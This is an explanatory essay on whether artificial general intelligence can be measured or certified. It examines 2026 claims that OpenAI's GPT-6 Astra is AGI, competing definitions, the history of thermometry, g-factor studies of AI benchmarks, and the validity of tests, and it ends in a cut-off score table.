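# Whether general intelligence can be measured or certified, and how governance documents should state their limits

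## The claim that AGI has arrived, and what it would take to check it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability that matches or exceeds that of humans, unlike programs that do one thing well, such as play chess. Definitions differ in detail. As Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the term was once used by a small group of researchers who kept trying to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when much of their field thought the idea absurd. Building AGI is now a stated goal of several large AI companies, and in September 2026 leaders of two major ones said that the goal had been reached or very nearly reached. Their statements gave practical importance to two older questions: whether anyone can measure general intelligence, and whether any institution could certify that a system has it.

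OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At a briefing for reporters, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). According to Axios, he ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, 2026), but told reporters, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

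On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He was answering the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that more than 100,000 chips were behind Astra and another 400,000 were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. An interest of that size does not make Huang's statement false, but it means he is not an independent judge of it.

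It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March he had told an interviewer that "we've achieved AGI", using the interviewer's definition of AGI as an AI able to build a company worth a billion dollars. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) covers the dispute that followed. TechSpot points out that his evidence then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In September he cited a new model.

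Brockman and Huang both left out most of what a person would need to check their claims. Brockman did not commit to a particular system. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one might meet most people's threshold, and he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He also did not make a formal declaration. When someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was making one, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that M.G. Siegler quotes. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman as making a historical claim that a period had begun, rather than claiming that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed.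 That seems a fair reading of Brockman, but it is harder to apply to Huang, who reported an event and attached no condition to it.

Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web reports that he used OpenAI's phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans", and attributes it to the company's charter. But the charter's wording, which Simon Willison reproduces, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet one of these descriptions without meeting the other. Whichever Brockman meant, he named no test for it and no passing score. He is OpenAI's president, but the company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed results without claiming that the model was AGI.

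### The AGI Society's comparison

The most systematic reply came on 10 September from the AGI Society, a scholarly association with its own conference and journal. Because neither speaker had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected the tests that researchers had proposed over several decades and compared Astra's public results with them.

Those results come mostly from benchmarks, which compare AI systems using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, ran its own test on Astra. The Society accepts all this as evidence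 on several of the parts or signs of general intelligence that researchers have proposed, and notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others.

The proposed tests differ widely in what they require. The oldest, Alan Turing's Imitation Game, requires a machine to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain from its design. Other tests in the literature that the Society reviews would need a body, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Others would need access to a labour market, such as the Nilsson Employment Test, which concerns paid jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, and Miles Brundage drew up a list of ten dissimilar tasks. Unusually, they also set a pass mark,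 proposing that a system completing at least eight would give strong evidence of generality.

The Society's table lists each test, what it evaluates and Astra's results. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the results column contains only the words "Prior GPT evidence", which refers to earlier OpenAI models and not to any new result from Astra. Elsewhere in the document, the Society itself cautions that capabilities spread over several systems are not necessarily capabilities of one. The caution concerns a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI disclosed within days of the two statements. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The proof had not yet been independently scrutinized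 when the Society wrote. An observer could easily credit the whole achievement to "OpenAI's AI" and count it towards the claim about Astra. The Society is right to object, because generality is supposed to be a property of a single system. A calculator and a chess program do not together make a general intelligence. By the same reasoning, evidence from an earlier GPT model can make it likely that Astra would pass the Imitation Game, but it is not a result for Astra.

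"There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI," the Society writes, adding that the problem is older than current models. Its comparison can therefore show how much the existing results cover, but not whether they amount to AGI, because somebody would first have to decide which tests count, with what weight and at what score. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, for example, was the highest score among the models that OpenAI compared but well short of the maximum, and without a threshold it is neither a pass nor a failure. Astra trails on other tests in OpenAI's own launch tables. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who uses benchmarks to argue that AGI arrived with Astra has to explain why that comparison does not count.

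### How experts took it

Some experts agree that AGI exists, but not always for reasons that support Huang's claim. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning when developers built the first large language models. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so the early language models count as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman ability. On this account, AGI existed years before September 2026, and Astra is a more able example of it. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an analyst at the consultancy Forrester also accepts Huang's conclusion, but thinks the post was closer to marketing than to measurement. The analyst accuses independent critics of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

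Marcus answered Huang within hours. He saw "no evidence and no definitions" in the post and called it an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Before Astra existed, he had argued with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that such claims confuse high benchmark performance with real-world flexibility, which they regard as the historical core of the idea of AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, doubted the claim because he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test". Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and with far less computation than today's models need.

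Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the objection most relevant to measurement. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because "there is no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" against which to judge it. A construct is a property, such as intelligence or anxiety, that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from test results. Psychologists have long worked with such constructs, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on decades of human test batteries that isolate one mental ability from another. If no stable construct exists, however, the public evidence cannot show whether Astra is AGI, so Johnson's premise supports suspending judgement more than it supports a denial.

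### Measuring, evaluating, declaring, certifying

People in this dispute often conflate four things that people did, or might have done, with Astra. These four things differ in what they require and who can do them.

Measuring an ability means assigning it a number by a procedure that others can repeat. This requires a set of tasks, a scoring rule and some reason to believe that the number reflects the ability and not something else. Researchers and benchmark makers usually do this work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes such a procedure, in which models play small, unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize first had about 500 members of the public play the games so that it could compare the number of actions a model needs with the number a typical person needs. It also reports the harness used for each score, which is the software around the model that sets its tools,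 its memory and how the task is presented to it. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, so the choice of harness can matter a great deal. ARC Prize measured skill at learning these games, and a number for general intelligence would need a further argument connecting the games to that construct.

TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials also omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by such work, so a reader would look for the GDPval result first. The omission is not evidence of how Astra would have scored.

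An evaluation starts with a question about a system, often about risk, and ends in a report. The evaluator needs access to the system, a plan, enough effort to draw out its best performance, and usually a threshold that separates an acceptable answer from a worrying one. Evaluators include developers testing their own models, government institutes and hired outsiders. For example, OpenAI and outside experts tested Astra's hacking ability with its production safeguards switched off and found that it could exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI concluded that the model met the "Critical" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. A threshold of this kind belongs to a capability scale, an ordered set of described levels on which people place AI systems. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which the AGI Society includes among its frameworks, is a scale for generality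 itself. After placing Astra at "Critical", OpenAI restricted what the released version would do, but it had made that judgement itself, under its own rules.

Anyone can declare that AGI exists. The declaration carries only as much weight as listeners give the speaker, unless a contract or law attaches an effect to it, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once did. Brockman declared an AGI era, and Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Neither had to present a measurement, but their prominence made it easy to assume that a measurement supported their claims.

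Certification takes the most work. Someone must write requirements precise enough to check, someone must gather evidence that the system meets them, and a body independent of the maker must formally endorse the result. None of this exists for AGI. The Next Web writes that there is no agreed definition, no independent test and "no regulator that certifies it". The US government did examine Astra before release, and Brockman told reporters that officials had requested no changes from OpenAI. But the June 2026 executive order that allows such access makes it voluntary and expressly does not authorize licensing or preclearance, so officials had no approval to grant or refuse. In Europe, the Commission gained powers in August to evaluate models once they are on the market. In both places, officials may examine a system closely without certifying anything about it, including its general intelligence.

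A benchmark result can easily become a claim that AGI has arrived as people restate it. ARC Prize measured Astra's performance on a set of games. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that it scores near the maximum, and Brockman spoke of an era. ARC Prize had tried to prevent the stronger claim from the start by writing, "We are not claiming that it is AGI." Three days later, Huang claimed without qualification that Astra was AGI.

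The claim that AGI has arrived raises two questions. Can any combination of tests show that a system has general intelligence? And when benchmark makers, developers or public bodies publish results that fall short of showing it, what should they tell readers about what remains unproven?

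## Whether disagreement about the definition rules out measurement

Many people who doubt that anyone can test for AGI argue that measuring a thing requires an agreed definition of it, and AGI has none, so nobody can measure whether a system is AGI. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer at Advanced Micro Devices, gave a version of this argument in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025). Because the goal is "so poorly defined", he said, researchers have no road map for reaching it and no "reliable way to identify it". Rebecca Johnson has similar reasons for her doubts about Astra.

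The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Almost nobody disputes that AGI lacks an agreed definition, but less may follow from this than Moskvichev concludes. The other premise is doubtful, because scientists have measured at least one important quantity before they could say what it was.

### What the definitions disagree about

Two surveyors who report different heights for a mountain disagree about one quantity, and a better instrument can settle the matter. Two sports fans who argue over whether a sprinter or a weightlifter is the better athlete may accept every time and every weight on record. Their disagreement is about what to count. Disputes about AGI mostly resemble the fans' argument, according to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which sorts the definitions by what each one treats as the achievement:

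- Task performance: the system matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks.
- Economic substitution: the system can do most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter.
- Position on a scale: the system reaches a certain rung for depth and breadth of ability, as in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI.
- Profile of human abilities: the system equals a well-educated adult in every main area of cognition, as in *A Definition of AGI*.
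- Efficiency in learning: the system acquires new skills from little experience, as in François Chollet's definition, on which the ARC-AGI tests rest.
- No achievement: critics in this group deny that a single definition is available or desirable.

Of the last three measurable approaches on this list, Aguilera Briones writes, "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities."

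Some definitions do not fit this sorting. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects a sample of definitions from 1976 to 2024. It includes the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and a later account on which strong AI would have to be conscious. Having a mind is not among the achievements on the list. Other definitions combine several achievements. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition requires systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can also replace people in almost any industrial or military operation.

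People disagree about how to define general intelligence, but this does not show that the quantities they propose cannot be measured. One group can measure learning efficiency while another measures the share of paid work that a system can do. If either group reports its number simply as "AGI", it cannot expect everyone to understand the same thing.

### One arrival claim, judged by each definition

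Aguilera Briones also built a procedure for judging how well each definition could settle a public dispute. It has five criteria, each with three grades: whether people can turn the definition into a test that competent judges would score alike; whether it requires breadth, either across domains fixed in advance or through transfer to unfamiliar conditions; whether it states if the system must set its own goals; whether it names the comparison group, such as the median adult or the expert; and whether the same rule gives comparable results over time. Aguilera Briones does not add the grades up, because a total would hide the differences.

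| What the definition counts | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy stated | Comparison group | Stable | Does the arrival claim pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, with favourable tasks |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Position on a scale | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
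| Profile of human abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency in learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No achievement | Low | — | — | — | — | No verdict possible |

A separate governance audit, which assigns no grades, records who wrote a definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter and has financial interests both for and against declaring AGI, since a declaration could help it raise money but also expose it to regulation. The charter assigns nobody to certify the result and provides no outside check. ARC Prize, by contrast, runs a public competition and discloses its incentives, though it keeps control of the tasks. Aguilera Briones does not treat such interests as evidence that a definition is wrong.

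The claim in the table's last column is that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones composed it from arguments common between 2023 and 2025. It passes only if the judge defines AGI by task performance and accepts the claimant's choice of tasks. Under the economic definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers across the economy. DeepMind's researchers had rated the leading models of the time "Emerging", a level below "Competent". The human-ability profile showed serious gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

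The claim is persuasive because it borrows the well-educated adult, whom *A Definition of AGI* uses as a standard for a whole profile of abilities, but compares AI with that adult only on selected tasks. A defender could reply that the demanding definitions require too much, since a system that does most of an educated adult's work hardly needs an adult's memory as well. Aguilera Briones grants that this reply has force. But it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and the defender should make it openly.

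These verdicts come from one person, who chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and the claim, and assigned every grade. Nobody has tested whether other judges would assign the same grades. Aguilera Briones regrouped the definitions to check whether the result held, but the new grouping kept the distinction between output and underlying capacity that the result depends on. The task-performance definition, which gets the worst grades of the measurable ones, is a composite that Aguilera Briones wrote. A proponent who fixed the tasks and the comparison group beforehand would earn better grades. The grades also depend on the assumption that definitions are meant to settle public disputes, and someone who wanted early warning of danger would weigh the criteria differently.

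The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and later results may change some verdicts. That is an inference from the later results, not a finding by Aguilera Briones. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the case for the "no" on learning efficiency, although ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. The "Emerging" placement concerned much weaker models, so a new assessment could well put current ones higher. Astra's score on AutomationBench is well short of the maximum and leaves the economic verdict undecided. Overturning the verdict on human abilities would require running the full set of tests on a newer system and finding no serious gaps.

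### Whether the dispute can end

More evidence may never resolve the disagreement over definitions. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality whose correct use competent speakers dispute endlessly. Calling something a work of art, for example, usually both describes and praises it, so people who agree on all the facts and aren't confused about the term can still apply it differently because their values differ.

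Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several of Gallie's marks of an essentially contested concept. The word expresses approval, it covers many abilities, new cases can change its use, and rival users know that others dispute it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare it to "health" and "well-being", which carry judgements about what is desirable. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it meets another of Gallie's conditions, that rival users recognize a common exemplar. Human beings are the obvious candidate, since all the measurable definitions in the table compare machines with people. But one definition is based on what people are paid for and another on how quickly they learn, so the agreement on an exemplar may be shallow. Intelligence is at least close to being an essentially contested concept, which is enough to make consensus on a definition of AGI unlikely.

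Contested concepts can still be measurable. Fairness, for example, has several incompatible mathematical definitions, and researchers can calculate a result for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a similar approach to poverty and social exclusion, which Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call "Ballung" concepts because their scope is fuzzy and depends on context. A single number loses part of what such a word means, so they recommend a table of indicators, or different measures for different purposes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took the same view of general intelligence in 2023, asking for a "multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition". People could measure a good deal with such a scorecard, but they could not use it to determine whether AGI had arrived.

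### Dropping the term or measuring something else

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The shared word creates an illusion of consensus, and its vagueness encourages bad science because researchers can fit many results to it afterwards. Talk of AGI also makes choices about values look like technical ones. Money and luck can determine which goals the field adopts, while promises of generality let developers postpone deciding what a system is for. Finally, many of the communities and disciplines that AI affects have no say in the goal. They would replace AGI with many specific goals and involve more people in choosing them.

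They take seriously the reply that better definitions would solve these problems. They credit the Levels of AGI with separating disputes that earlier accounts conflated, and concede that further work might do more. But they argue that people often want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word invites hype "no matter how well or poorly defined". These are good reasons for researchers to be specific, but they don't prove that AGI is unmeasurable. Advising researchers to pursue specific goals even presupposes that people can tell when they have met them. Chief executives could also go on announcing AGI if researchers gave up the word.

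In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, that a system should perform well across many tasks; stability, that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters; and realism, that a single underlying capacity, intelligence, produces the successes. They keep only generality. They point out that models with higher ARC-AGI scores do not always do better on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences, or on practical tasks such as extracting information from text.

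Dhar and colleagues start their formal definition with a task distribution Q, the set of possible tasks together with how often each occurs. A model's score on task t is f(t), between 0 and 1, and its generality is the average of f(t) over tasks drawn from Q. Stability replaces Q with a fixed subset of tasks, and realism adds a hidden quantity from which all the scores derive. To argue that generality needs neither, they imagine three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares for only handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds no single quantity that serves all three sports. The third optimizes average performance across the sports and succeeds. The example clarifies the distinction but proves little, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate how each robot turns out.

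Choosing Q is harder. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on office tasks and 0.2 on household tasks, while model B scores 0.7 and 0.6. If 90% of the tasks are office tasks, A averages 0.83 and B averages 0.69. If half are office tasks, A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.65, so the ranking reverses. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample" of tasks, but people who define AGI by paid work and people who define it by human cognition disagree about what the sample should represent.

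Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average also hides whether a model fails on easy tasks or hard ones, so they give a second measure. Let ψ(h) be the model's average success at difficulty h, and let m be the mean difficulty, weighted by success. The spread S satisfies S² = ∫(h − m)²ψ(h)dh, and generality is 1/S. Taken literally, this formula can rate a model as less general when it solves more tasks. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has S² = 1/12, so its generality is about 3.5. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has S² = 2/3 and a generality of about 1.2. Generality may well be a better target than intelligence, but measuring it still requires a sound formula and an agreed set of tasks.

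*Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes testing competence at real work, because tests based on intuitions about intelligence have a poor record. In one example, developers would train a system only on material from before the publication of the Bitcoin white paper, so that it could not recall the answer. They would then give it the earlier research that the white paper built on and see whether it could produce an equivalent solution. The test would be informative, but it measures research ability, and someone who defines AGI differently could accept the result without accepting that it shows AGI.

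### How people measured temperature before they had a theory of it

Measurement does not always need an agreed definition. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, traces how scientists measured temperature long before they had a settled theory of it, and used the measurements to improve the concept.

Early thermometer makers faced a circular problem much like the one in the argument about AGI, as NYU lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* explain. Nobody can observe temperature directly as a number, so an experimenter infers it from something visible, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. That inference needs a law relating height to temperature, but testing the law requires already knowing the temperatures. The choice of liquid also affected the readings. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agreed at 0°C and 100°C because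 their makers had calibrated them at those points, but when the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one 26°C.

Even the thermometer's fixed points were hard to establish. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that the best thermometers of the 1770s gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, then heated it to 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually found that steam at a specified pressure was a more reliable standard than boiling water.

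Physicists could not yet tell from theory which thermometer was right. Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for air thermometers on the basis of caloric, a supposed substance of heat that physicists later stopped believing in. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers using hardly any theory, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they gave the true temperature. Lord Kelvin's theory of absolute temperature came later, and physicists still needed gas thermometers to apply it in practice.

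Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. In NYU's summary, scientists start with an existing system of knowledge, which they may suspect is imperfect, and use it to build a better one that can correct the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the circle is harmless because people refine their answers to "what is this quantity?" and "what counts as measuring it?" together. The philosopher Thalos goes further and argues that establishing that a quantity is measurable is in an important sense prior to theorizing, though not always earlier in time. The premise is therefore false as a general rule, because a rough concept can be enough to start with.

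### Whether AI testing has an equivalent

AI researchers can use this defence only if their tests have some of what made thermometry work. Early thermometry started with a rough order that people already accepted, since anyone could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice. AI has a little of this, since few people would deny that Astra is more capable than the first language models. But people have no comparable intuition for ranking a model that excels at mathematics but remembers badly against a person who remembers well but is bad at mathematics.

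Human performance can serve as a fixed point if testers specify the humans as carefully as experimenters came to specify the steam. ARC Prize began to do this by testing its games on members of the public. However, developers can prepare a model for a benchmark, which is a problem that steam does not have. Science News reports that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to its test data while building o3, an earlier model. A high score may then reflect familiarity with the problems rather than the ability the test is meant to measure.

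Regnault's requirement of agreement is also hard for AI tests to meet. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, from different harnesses, were far apart. If, as Regnault assumed, a real property has only one value in a given situation, one of these scores must be wrong. A tester could reasonably answer that a model with a different harness is a different system, but then testers have to agree on what the system is before they can compare its scores. New versions of a test cause a similar problem. Aguilera Briones praises how openly ARC Prize replaced ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2, but points out that scores on the two are not directly comparable.

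Even if researchers overcame these problems and made each type of test consistent with itself, the types could still disagree with each other. NYU's notes raise the same possibility for thermometers. Several types might have passed Regnault's test and still given different readings, and his method would then not have clearly shown which type to use. This could easily happen in AI if one reliable test measured human-like abilities, another measured learning efficiency, and the two ranked systems differently. Physicists eventually had Kelvin's theory to guide them. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI measurement as nascent, without the formal foundations of physical and psychological measurement. Further work might supply those foundations, or it might show that "general intelligence" covers several quantities that need separate names.

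A good scale would also leave open whether AGI has arrived. A thermometer measures temperature, but people decide what counts as "hot", and they set different thresholds for a bath and an oven. Deciding what counts as AGI likewise requires a threshold. Researchers can keep measuring particular abilities and improving their concepts without choosing one. But anyone who announces that a system is AGI has to choose a definition, a set of tasks, a comparison group and a pass mark first, and the announcement is informative only to the extent that those choices are explicit.

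## Whether one score can measure general intelligence

For more than a century, psychologists have summarized people's results on very different mental tests with one number, g, for general intelligence. This may seem to settle which abilities count towards general intelligence in people and how much each one counts. If machines had a g too, researchers could perhaps calculate it from existing benchmarks and stop arguing about definitions.

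### What g is and is not

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. This pattern was not inevitable, since time spent on vocabulary might have come at the expense of geometry, so that people who scored higher on one scored lower on the other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later evidence for the positive manifold from many populations and sets of tests.

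To calculate g, a researcher gives several tests to many people and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between people. If n tests all correlate at r, this sum captures (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the total variance. That share is 20% for five unrelated tests and 60% for five tests that correlate at 0.5. For human test batteries, it is typically between 40% and 60%. Separately constructed batteries produce values of g that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health, so it is not just a product of one particular test.

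The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges human abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they have learned. The top layer is g, the general factor of intelligence. Psychologists built the model from a century of statistical work on test scores. According to *A Definition of AGI*, almost all major IQ tests that clinicians give individually now follow it.

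None of this shows what causes g. Spearman suspected a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists proposed processing speed or a particular brain network. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that needs no single cause. If every test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them, their scores will correlate. Others think the correlations arise because abilities help one another grow during childhood. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from g as a cause, which is not. A statistic can summarize things without causing them, as an inflation index does with prices.

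Because g summarizes differences among people, it leaves out whatever people have in common. Nearly every adult can remember yesterday's conversation, so a test of that ability would hardly change anyone's g, but the ability could matter a great deal to whether a machine is generally intelligent. A researcher who tests only one system cannot calculate g for it, because there are no differences to summarize.

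### One factor in AI models

Krakauer applied the method to AI by treating models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. One component captured 90% of the variance in those results, far more than it does in people's test results.

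Some of this correlation comes from progress over time. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so in a sample that spans several years, newer models tend to do better than older ones on every benchmark. To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted from each score the amount that the model's release date would predict. The average correlation on the five benchmarks fell to 0.71 and the share to 77%, which is still a strong general factor.

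The rise and fall in Krakauer's title comes from analysing shorter periods separately. The share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies specializing their models, for example in coding or long chains of reasoning. But each figure is based on only seven models. The later models also scored higher, averaging 80% against 59%. When scores cluster near the maximum, random differences make up more of the remaining variation, which weakens correlations even if no company specializes. The steeper fall in the abstract, to 64%, is based on four models and four benchmarks, too few for a significance test.

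Krakauer then removed the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the calculation itself produces most of that result. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, whatever they measure. The pairs that still correlated positively, competition mathematics with advanced science and school arithmetic with coding, are more informative than the average.

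A much larger study supports the general factor but not the rest of the model of human intelligence. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 AI models and 12 tests, but could not interpret the four broader abilities they expected beneath it. The general factor need not mean that each AI model has something like general intelligence. Many scores could also rise together because the models learn from overlapping internet text, or because developers tune them to well-known benchmarks.

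### What makes a number a measure

A factor is a pattern in scores, and reading a score as a measure of intelligence requires further evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies psychologists' usual requirements to tests of AI agents. Content validity means that a test covers the whole ability, not only the part that is easy to score. Criterion validity means that its scores correlate with some outcome outside the test, such as performance at work. Construct validity is the broadest requirement. Evidence for it includes the other two, and also whether scores correlate with those on related tests but not with those on unrelated ones. If scores on an intelligence test for models correlated mainly with the length of their answers, the test would be a poor measure of intelligence even if its questions were carefully chosen.

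A measure also has to be reliable. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter say that a test should give the same individual about the same score each time.

Comparing people with machines also requires measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model of equal ability must have the same chance of getting any given score. Formally, P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ), where X is the score, θ the ability and G the group.

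Suppose a person and a model both score 75% on a law exam. The person has seen none of the questions before, so 75% is a fair estimate of their score on a fresh set. But half of the questions closely resemble ones in the model's training data. The model gets 95% of those right and 55% of the others, for an average of 75%, so on a fresh set it would score about 55%. The exam may be good for comparing law graduates, but it gives the person and the model the same score for different abilities.

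Examiners also leave out abilities they can take for granted in people, such as remembering a client from one meeting to the next. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet complains that intelligence tests for humans assume a good deal of prior knowledge without describing it. The answer format can matter too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a pilot in which nine people solved text versions of Raven's matrices, puzzles that require finding the rule behind a pattern. Their average accuracy was similar whether they chose from eight answers or produced their own. Models' accuracy differed much more between the two formats. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect in humans, but if the contrast holds, a tester could make a model look better or worse relative to people just by changing the answer format.

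A model's test scores may also not match its behaviour. Reynolds describes a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes. The models' answers reproduced several correlations found in humans, such as the one between sexism and racism. Yet the questionnaires ranked the models differently than their behaviour on matched tasks did, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. The study measured attitudes rather than abilities, but models' scores on a human intelligence test could likewise correlate plausibly with one another and have little connection to what the models do.

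### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors published in October 2025, is the most developed attempt to turn the CHC model into a single score for machines. It uses a well-educated adult as its standard and divides that adult's cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each. A system that scores 100% on this scale counts as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
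|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
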